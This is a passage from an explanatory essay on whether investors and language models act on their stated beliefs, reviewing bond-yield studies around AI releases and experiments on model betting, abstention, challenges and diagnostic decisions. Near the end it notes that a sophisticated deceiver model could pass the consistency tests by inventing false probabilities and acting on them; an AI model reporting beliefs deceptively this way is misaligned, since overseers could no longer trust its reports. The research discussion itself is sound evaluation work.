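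A third test checks directly whether the two groups differ, since a clear effect in one and none in the other does not prove that they do. It ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two rankings. With the 15-day window, the correlation for ten-year inflation-linked bonds was 0.61, so the more a release brought the forecast date forward, the more yields tended to fall. With the 30-day window, it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

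One or two unusual events could also distort a sample of 30. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors into buying safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around good news every time, though the result was no longer statistically significant when some sets of two or three dates were left out.

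### What did investors conclude?

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a version of the formula above. Compared with other dates, real yields for lending more than ten years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. Uncertainty about long-run growth should lower yields more at longer horizons, but the falls showed no such pattern, which leaves the growth and extinction terms to explain them. If γ is 2 and only growth expectations changed, investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points. If growth expectations stayed the same, investors instead cut their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money, since a bond would be worthless in both cases.

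Either belief looks strange when added up over 30 releases. The first would mean AI progress had lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The second would mean the yearly probability of an extreme outcome had fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Since a probability can't be negative, investors must have put it at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT came out, or at least about 45% over 20 years. With any normal level of growth and impatience, the formula would then have given a real rate well above the 1.6% of late 2022.

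Bond prices are further evidence against the second belief. At long maturities, ordinary government bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones. If investors had changed their minds only about extinction, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked one that pay out on the same day would have risen by the same proportion, because both would be worthless after extinction. Investors may also have come to expect less inflation, which would explain the difference.

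Andrews and Farboodi find the formula's assumptions implausible and discuss several other explanations. One, from Maresca, is that good news about AI makes the typical bond buyer expect to be poorer. Ricardo Caballero has proposed instead that the gains from AI go to wealthy households, who save much of them and so push down interest rates. This could happen even if everyone expected to be better off.

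Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that the bonds became safer. If AI makes the economy grow, the American government will collect more tax and repay its debts more easily, so lenders will accept a lower yield. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases. It would probably have fallen if lenders had become less worried.

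Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of their study and separated closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, from open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This fits the explanations based on inequality, since a free model should spread the gains more widely. But there were few major open releases in this period, and many came from two companies, Meta and DeepSeek, so something else about those dates may explain the difference.

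None of these theories explains why yields did not rise around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the disappointing ones.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (September 2025) introduced an earlier version, which covered only 2023 and 2024, with "No". Under the simple formula, falling yields do suggest that investors were not expecting faster growth. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI companies. This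 also seems too strong, because investors who thought that AI would slightly reduce inflation or put some office workers out of a job would also have reason to buy long-term bonds.

### Three investors and one yield

The same yield can fit very different beliefs. The table shows three bond buyers who would all accept the 2.75% that the 30-year bond paid in March 2026. Each has an impatience of 1% a year.

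| What the buyer expects | Risk aversion (γ) | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Her spending will grow by 1.75% a year, with no risk of extinction | 1 | 1 + 1.75 |
| AI will shrink her spending by 1.25% a year, with a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1 | 1 − 1.25 + 3 |
| Her spending will grow by 5% a year, give or take 3.7 points | 2 | 1 + 10 − 8.25 |

The first buyer expects nothing unusual from AI, the second is terrified of it and the third expects a boom but isn't sure how big it will be. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know how cautious the buyers are and whether they expect to share in the gains. Strong beliefs about AI also don't affect the yield if the people who hold them don't trade bonds.

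A very high real rate would be much stronger evidence of what investors believe than a low one. Suppose the 30-year real rate would exceed 10% in 30% of the cases in which investors expected transformative AI soon, and in 1% of the cases in which they didn't. These numbers are invented, but Maresca's two models are a good reason not to put the first close to 100%. A rate above 10% would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 and raise the probability that investors expect transformative AI soon from 50% to 97%. A lower rate would have a ratio of about 0.7 and reduce it only from 50% to 41%.

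## Language models asked to bet or abstain

A researcher testing a language model can try to set its goals by writing a utility function into the prompt, whereas an economist can't tell bond buyers how cautious to be. The prompt might tell the model to maximise its expected winnings, or warn it that it will lose nine points for a wrong answer. If the model adopts those goals, its choices are evidence of its credences. If it doesn't, the identification problem remains, because the model may be following some other habit or goal that it acquired in training.

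### Do models bet on their own forecasts?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). They first checked that the models could bet sensibly. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. A model should stake everything on the underpriced side if its utility is linear, and a third of its money if its utility is logarithmic, by the same formula as a trader in a prediction market. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right. The others sometimes staked the wrong amount, but only Gemma ever chose the wrong side.

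The main experiment used open questions from Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first asked a model for a forecast. They recorded either the probability it stated or the token probability of it answering "T" for true instead of "F" for false. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet, stressing that it should bet in line with its beliefs. If the model had given an event a 40% chance and the market's probability was 60%, it should have bet on No.

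No model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. When Pal and colleagues asked the models to bet according to logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from those implied by their forecasts than if they had bet nothing.

The market price may have changed the models' beliefs, which is a form of the interference problem. A model that sees other forecasters disagree with it has good reason to move its forecast towards theirs, especially if it takes the market to be fair. But this explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. If the model in the example gives equal weight to its own 40% and the market's 60%, it ends up at 50%, and No is still the better bet. If it defers to the market completely, it has no reason to bet on either side. Its choices might then match its original forecast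 only half the time, but it is hard to see why they would match less often.

The bets weren't random either. Each model bet once under linear utility and once under logarithmic utility, and the sides it chose in the two cases had a correlation of about 0.9. Perhaps some models bet on the outcome they think is more likely, regardless of the price. A model that gives Yes a 70% chance should bet on No if Yes costs 80 cents, but it might still bet on Yes because it thinks Yes is more likely. The coin test would not have revealed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

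The forecast and the bet may also come from different reasoning. A model that has to answer "T" or "F" immediately cannot reason first, but it may work out a new probability before it bets. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may miss the belief a model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both explanations may be partly right.

### Searching for an answer, or defending one

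Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments that didn't involve a price. In one, they asked trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian, and measured each model's confidence in its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the same question but offered a search tool that would reliably give correct answers, and told the model to use it only if it was unsure. "Unsure" has no exact threshold, so they checked only whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower. A score of 1 would mean that it always did, and 0 would mean no relationship. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's verbalised probabilities and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relationship with whether the model searched.

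In the other experiment, a model answered a question about code, general facts, science or arithmetic, and the researchers replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". They recorded whether the model kept its answer. They challenged right and wrong answers alike, but nothing in the conversation indicated this, so a model may reasonably change its answer because the user could know better. Suppose users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that an answer is right by four. A model that was 90% confident should become 69% confident and keep its answer, while one that was 60% confident should become 27% confident and abandon it.

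The test therefore measures only whether a model defends its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The model's estimate of how reliable users are doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for every question. All the models passed to some extent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did clearly best, while the Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models. The ranking was different in the betting experiment, where the GPT models did badly, so consistency doesn't seem to be a single trait that a model has or lacks.

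Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Pal and colleagues told the three open models to end their answers with a confidence percentage, the score rose by 0.19 if they measured confidence by sampling (asking a question repeatedly to see how stable the answer is), but by only 0.01 if they used token probabilities. Thinking about its confidence may help a model act on it, just as asking for predictions changed how some people played matching pennies.

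Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the three experiments, though this is a rough figure because it comes from only seven models. It is still a reason not to assume that a model with accurate confidence will act on it.

### When should a model keep quiet?

Answering a question can itself be a bet, if a wrong answer costs something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model whose credence in its answer is c should answer when its expected score is at least zero:

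c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0

Rearranging gives

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 9 it needs to be 90% confident, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties of up to 100 in the prompts of ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from a test of school arithmetic, a test of graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, so they weren't raising it to justify answering.

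Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if the formula had used their stated confidence to decide for them. The table shows the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so the worst possible score is close to −1 at any high penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the formula | Score from its own decisions | Score if the formula had decided |
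|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The formula raised every model's score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but didn't use it. That conclusion overstates how useful the stated confidence was on this test. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any score in the table. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. Much of the improvement came from answering less often, which would have helped even if the models had skipped questions at random.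 On the graduate-level science questions, where most of the models were much better calibrated, the formula still helped, but usually by less than 0.1 points averaged over all the penalties.

The poor calibration also makes the third column misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores highest of the six, with 62% of its decisions fitting the formula. It nearly always answered, and at these penalties the formula calls for answering only when confidence is above 90%. Its decisions therefore fit mostly because it was almost certain of answers that were usually wrong.

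Some of the violations were also minor. A model that answers with 95% confidence when the penalty is 100 should have abstained, but its confidence is only 4 points below the threshold. Dividing the average violation size by the violation rate shows that Qwen3-Next's confidence was typically about 5 points on the wrong side of the threshold, while GPT-5 nano's was about 46. Rounding confidence to a convenient number could easily explain the 5-point error but not the 46-point one.

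Wang and colleagues may have encouraged the models to answer by calling each one "a careful expert test-taker" and asking for its best answer. They also tried telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, which made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the models hadn't merely overlooked the option, though the new prompt still included the request for a best answer.

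### Abstaining as a habit

If a model answers nearly every question, the fact that it answered one is very weak evidence that it believes its answer. Suppose it attempts 99% of questions when its credence in its answer is high and 97% when its credence is low. An answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 in favour of high credence. An abstention is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3 in favour of low credence, but a researcher will rarely see one.

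The habit may come from how models are trained and tested. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalty is then 0, so the formula gives a threshold of 0 and a model should guess however unsure it is. Wang and colleagues cite research connecting models' guessing to training and testing practices of this kind. A model that learned to guess under such rules might keep guessing when a prompt announces different ones, much as Schwitzgebel's driver heads for the closed bridge.

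Other models abstain freely when a researcher asks in a different way. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence before telling them they could abstain. He then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, four models answered between 54% and 65% correctly, but the share of answers they withheld ranged from 9% to 72%. Differences in knowledge can't explain such a wide range, so the models must have had very different standards for giving an answer, or very different estimates of how much they knew.

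A single model's abstentions are more informative when compared with each other. Suppose we pick one answer that a model gave and one that it withheld. If its stated confidence were unrelated to the decision to answer, the answer it gave would have the higher confidence half the time. Kumaran calculated how often it did, then repeated the calculation with right and wrong answers. When models chose from ten confidence labels, their confidence typically predicted the decision 13 percentage points better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

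Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a readiness to stand by an answer than as an estimate of whether it is correct. This gives users who rely on the number reason for caution, but it is more encouraging for an observer who wants to know what the model believes, because a person's mistaken beliefs also predict her actions better than they predict the facts. However, readiness to commit isn't the same as credence, since a bold person and a timid one may be equally sure of an answer but not equally ready to commit to it. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness, as one would expect if stated confidence partly measured boldness.

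### Captures in a game with a hidden king

Games let researchers compare what a model says with what it does many times in a row. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) designed a chess variant in which a player can secretly make another piece the royal one, and whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Joshi scored these probabilities afterwards using the computer's record of the game.

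Most of the data came from 80 games played by one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If it had been well calibrated, at least 31 of them should have been royal, but only one was.

This is evidence that the model was terribly calibrated, but not that it acted against its beliefs. Someone who thinks a piece is probably royal should capture it, since that would win the game. The problem was also hard. Once players could move the crown, no method Joshi tried, including a purpose-built program with full access to the game's records, reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance of being royal, so the model was wrong to be confident at all.

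Joshi checked whether the model acted on its beliefs by looking at 91 captures it made on turns when it had named at least two suspects. It took a named piece in 26.4% of them, about as often as it would have if its captures had nothing to do with its suspicions. Joshi describes a game in which the model divided 90% of its probability between two pieces, gave a third no chance, and then captured the third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won.

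A rook is worth taking even if it isn't royal, so many of these captures were probably reasonable whatever the model believed about the hidden king. They are therefore weak evidence about those beliefs. To learn more, an experimenter would have to penalize captures of any piece that isn't royal.

The results for Flash-Lite may not apply to other models. Joshi cites a separate comparison of fifteen models in which Flash-Lite had the worst calibration by a wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8 confident captures and GPT-5 mini in 2 of 14, but these samples are too small to conclude much about either model.

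### Is the belief wrong, or the choice?

A model can make a bad decision because it has the wrong probability or because it fails to act on the right one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by giving models problems with a known correct probability and all the costs stated.

Suppose a model has to decide whether to issue a hail warning. The penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed storm, so it should warn if the chance of hail is above 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If the true chance is 40%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for not warning, so not warning loses 1 on average. Sun and colleagues calculate the loss that would come from acting on the model's reported probability and attribute it to belief. They attribute any difference between that loss and the actual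 one to choice.

| Reported chance of hail | Decision | Loss from belief | Loss from choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Warn | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Don't warn | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | Don't warn | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | Warn | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the model's decision is better than its report. This could be luck, but if it happens often, the model is probably using a different probability to decide than the one it reports.

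In their main test, Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and used nine ratios of penalties. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes of either kind that lost them points when they could reason before answering. With five features, these models began to lose points, mainly because their probabilities were wrong.

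GPT-5.5 did much worse without reasoning, and even in the simplest cases its decisions often didn't fit the probabilities it reported. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. With reasoning it reliably chose the better option, but without reasoning it did so only 87% to 90% of the time. So at least some of its inconsistency came from difficulty with arithmetic, and doesn't show a hidden belief that differed from its report.

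This is a reason to be careful about applying the betting results to newer models. Pal and colleagues' seven models all date from 2025 or earlier, and several can't reason at length before answering. A reasoning model could well bet more consistently. But reasoning didn't help every model in Wang and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 fitted the formula on Humanity's Last Exam even less often with reasoning than without it. A table of past cases also specifies exactly what to calculate, whereas a question about a company's revenue doesn't.

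Training can also improve a model's decisions while only slightly improving the probabilities it reports. Sun and colleagues found this when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for good decisions about invented data, hail warnings and patients' symptoms. When they asked it for a probability just before the decision, much of the improvement in its decisions disappeared. The model seems to have learned to decide from the evidence without using the probability it would have reported. An observer who inferred its credence from those decisions would get a sensible number that differs from the one the model gives when asked.

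### When choices follow reports

Some agreement between a model's probabilities and its choices is guaranteed. If a model asked to choose between two brands of nappies gives "Pampers" a token probability of 70%, it will choose Pampers in about 70% of repeated runs, because it picks its words according to those probabilities. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call these token probabilities "model belief", but only as a convenient label. They prove that the average probability equals the average choice rate even when the model writes different text before choosing. Comparing such a probability with the choice it produces therefore doesn't test consistency. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probability of one answer, "T", with a later bet.

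Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found much better agreement between models' stated credences and their decisions than the betting experiment did. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts to write computer code, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. With each offer, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed and whether it accepted. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly what an expected utility maximiser with the same credences would have chosen.

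The test was easier to pass than the one with penalties. At equal stakes, a model should accept any contract it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of completing, so an overconfident model that accepts nearly everything will look consistent. But some models accepted fewer contracts as they failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half, although its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues explain this as risk aversion, which they estimated from the models' own decisions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to fit to those decisions. If the model had privately become more pessimistic than its stated estimates suggested, its decisions could have looked the same.

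Scientific work is a more realistic test, because a model usually has some idea of what it is looking for. Akke, Yang and colleagues (*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, 2026) asked five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, to choose batches of experiments on proteins, catalysts and other materials. Another model read their written reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best design. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the batches by counting how often each ingredient appeared. Over 13,484 pieces of reasoning, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76.

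The match is close, but the models wrote their reasoning just before choosing, so the text often amounted to a plan for the batch. The second model could have read the choice in the plan and reported it as a belief. Akke and colleagues think this wasn't the main reason for the match, because the second model often gave a high probability to ingredients that didn't appear in the batch. Even so, the betting experiment differs in using only beliefs that a researcher elicited in another conversation, not beliefs the model had just written down.

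The same models talked about exploring new possibilities in 92% of their reasoning, yet mostly chose designs close to ones they had already tested. How strongly a model said it wanted to explore was unrelated to how unusual its next choices were. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were sincere but not very good at exploring, although an observer might conclude from the choices that the models preferred safe bets or thought the best design was nearby. When the researchers removed the list of earlier results from the prompt, the models explored again.

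## Testing whether one belief explains a model's answers and choices

A model that bets against its own forecast may be betting badly or reporting badly, or it may have no single credence behind both answers. An experimenter can't tell which from one report and one bet, especially without knowing whether the model has adopted the goal in the prompt. In two studies from 2026, researchers therefore collected reports and decisions about hundreds of cases and tested whether one credence per case could explain both, without assuming that the model had any particular goal.

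### What would count as a belief?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT. In the version that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) contrasts people, who pass this test, with apples, which don't. A thermostat is a harder case, because an observer can predict its behavior perfectly by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder. Interpretationists can reply that the observer could predict the same behavior just as easily from a description of the switch. Nobody can predict what a large language model will write from an equally simple description of how it works.

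In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. Geologists accept that plates exist because their best theory includes them. He thinks beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, and that a model needn't store them in any particular form.

Other philosophers want to know what happens inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. A model can't collect its winnings and may not want them, so bets and scoring rules lose the force they have with people. They proposed looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some pattern in the model's activity that marks a sentence as true or false, and set out four conditions that it should meet:

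- **Accuracy.** It should mostly be right about things the model ought to know, such as capital cities.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work for cities, numbers and job candidates.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when deciding what to write. If a researcher alters the representation so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

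A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy, coherence and use also apply to the probabilities a model reports, so researchers can test for them without examining the model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile and should start from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's complaint that models don't do much has weakened since 2024, because models now choose laboratory experiments and accept contracts.

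### Doubts about every measurement

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think that scientists mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident. On this reading, the scientists are attributing to the model a mental state of the same kind as a human credence, which helps cause its answers. Keeling and Street find it plausible, but not established, that models have such states. For example, a model that finds its way around a simulated building by typing commands and then describes the layout may have degrees of confidence about where the rooms are, or it may be exploiting patterns in how people write about buildings.

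Keeling and Street also argue that the usual methods might fail to measure a model's credences even if it has some. A model picks its words partly at random, so a report of 75% is one of several numbers it could have given. Researchers can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but the result then depends on a setting called *temperature*. The model gives each possible token a score x and assigns it a probability proportional to

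e^(x/T)

where T is the temperature. With two possible answers, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose a model favours "Yes" over "No" by 3 to 1 when T is 1, so that it answers "Yes" 75% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it answers "Yes" 90% of the time, and at a temperature of 2 it does so 63% of the time.

Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change what a model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all possible tokens. This keeps the sampling settings from distorting the share of "Yes" answers, but they still see no good account of why that share should match a credence.

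Token probabilities have a different problem. They are probabilities of words, and a researcher has to decide how to turn them into a credence in a claim. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 10%, "No" 20% and "Probably" 12%, and irrelevant words share the rest. Its credence could be 50%, counting only "Yes", 60%, counting "Yes" and "Sure", or 75%, counting those two as a share of the clear answers ("Yes", "Sure" and "No"). It is unclear how any of these methods should count "Probably", and wording the question differently would change all the numbers.

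These are good reasons not to equate a credence with any one measurement, but they don't show that credences can't be measured. Vanguard's clients also gave noisy answers about the stock market, and economists learned more about their expectations by combining two of those answers.

### When a decision reveals more than the report

In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, a model stated the probability of an illness and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks involved heart disease, diabetes, feverish children and crying children, with 200 patients in each. The researchers tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on each task, giving 16 pairings of model and task.

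Their first test compares the model's decisions with whether each patient is actually ill. If the stated probability captures everything the model believes about a patient's illness, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The table shows two ways its decisions might turn out.

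| Decision | Patients | Number ill if the report is complete | Number ill if the decision leaks information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) |
| Rule out | 60 | 18 (30%) | 10 (17%) |

The report is perfectly calibrated in both cases. But in the last column, patients whom the model diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as those it didn't, so it must have used information that it left out of its report. An agent whose credence was 0.3 for all 100 patients would have no way to pick out the sick ones, whatever its attitude to missed diagnoses and false alarms, and even if it decided at random.

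The size of the leak also matters. An observer who predicts a 30% chance for everyone has an average squared error of 0.21. An observer who also knows the decisions can predict 50% for the first group and 17% for the second, which lowers the error by 13%, to 0.183.

Yamin and colleagues first estimated a statistic that is zero only if the decision adds no information about the illness. It was reliably above zero in all 16 pairings of model and task, so every model failed the test on every task. They then measured how much adding the decision improved predictions. The error fell by 10% to 22% in the heart disease task and by about 30% for Llama on diabetes, but in seven pairings it fell by less than 2% or not at all. DeepSeek-R1 clearly failed the test on crying children, yet adding its decisions made the predictions slightly worse. The size of the improvement therefore seems a better guide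 than the fact that every pairing failed.

A leak doesn't prove that the model was withholding information. Suppose its credence that a patient is ill is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, but it happens to write 30% for both. If it diagnoses only the first, its decisions will reveal more about who is ill than its reports do, even though it used the same credence for each patient's report and decision. Rounding the reports would have the same effect.

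Yamin and colleagues assume no particular utility function, but they assume that the model's utility depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model wrongly thinks that age has no effect on heart disease, but is more willing to diagnose older patients because it thinks a missed diagnosis would be worse for them. Its decisions would then carry information about who is ill that its reports lack, even if those reports were sincere. The researchers count a preference like this as part of the model's belief. They have good reason to, because if utility could vary with every detail of the patient, it could explain any pattern of decisions without any reference to belief.

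### Do decisions follow the stated probability?

A model could pass the first test by reporting random numbers and making random decisions, because neither would be related to who is ill. The second test is whether decisions shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With only two options, the model should diagnose more often when it states a higher probability. The test is more complicated when the model can also defer. A sensible model might rule out an illness at 10%, defer at 40% and diagnose at 80%, so deferring would become more common and then less common as the probability rises.

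To allow for this, each decision gets a weight for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when they are healthy. In this invented example, the weights are 0 for ruling out the illness, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
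| 80% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

The weighted average rises at each step, so the model passes. Yamin and colleagues don't know a model's goals, so they search for any weights that would make the average rise. This makes the test easy to pass. Even a model that ruled out the illness more often when it gave the illness a higher probability would pass, because its choices would fit an agent that wanted to get its diagnoses wrong.

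Nine of the 16 pairings clearly passed, and six were consistent with an average that never falls but is sometimes flat. The other, Llama on feverish children, failed, though with the most favourable weights its average fell by only 0.01 at the worst step. No model clearly passed on diabetes. A model that makes the same decision for nearly everybody can't pass by much, whatever it believes, because its decisions hardly shift.

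The two tests are also the most that an observer can ask for without looking inside the model or assuming something about its goals. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, some nearly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would behave in the same way. (A nearly rational agent tends to choose what is better by its own lights, but with some randomness.)

However, an agent with quite different credences might behave the same way. Suppose a model halves every probability before reporting it, so that it writes 30% when its credence is 0.6. Its reports contain the same information as its credences and put the patients in the same order, so it does as well on both tests as it would if it reported its credences unchanged. Passing the tests therefore can't establish that a model that reports 30% has a credence of 0.3. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently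 sophisticated deceiver would pass, since it could invent a false probability for each patient and act consistently on it.

The tests also don't show whether a model's probabilities fit together, which is part of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence. Suppose half the patients exercise, and a model gives a 10% chance of diabetes to those who do and 40% to those who don't. It should give 25% to a patient if it doesn't know whether they exercise. Yamin and colleagues checked sums of this kind and found that the models usually made much larger errors than a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests weren't necessarily better at this. People's probabilities are often inconsistent too, so these errors are weak evidence that the models have no beliefs.

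Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, as under the quadratic rule. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers just asked again. Llama's changed considerably more, which fits its poor results on the first test.

### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has a hidden credence z about each case, and that every answer it gives reflects z with some noise. If so, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

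The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model considered whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

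For each case, the researchers asked nine models 16 separate questions. Three asked for a likelihood, given as a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient, and the other 12 presented the same choice in three ways at four levels.

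| Say yes if the probability is at least | Cost of missing a case, compared with a false alarm | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 points or lose 1 |

The three versions in each row should lead to the same decision. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even at a credence of one third, and so does screening if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

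A single number could encode any pattern of answers if there were no limits on how the answers depended on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple relationship, in which the chance of saying yes rises steadily with z. In odds, it is

odds of saying yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

Here t is the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how sharply its answers switch from no to yes around t. Suppose t is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and z is one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. The ratio of z's odds to t's odds is then 2. If β is 2, the odds of saying yes are 2², or 4 to 1, so the model says yes 80% of the time. If β is 8, it says yes 99.6% of the time. The researchers estimated t and β from the model's own answers, so t could differ from the threshold in the prompt.

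They then took cases they hadn't used for these estimates, inferred z from the three likelihood answers, and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. For example, if a model agreed to screen one patient and not another, the prediction should be higher for the first. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the less capable ones did much worse.

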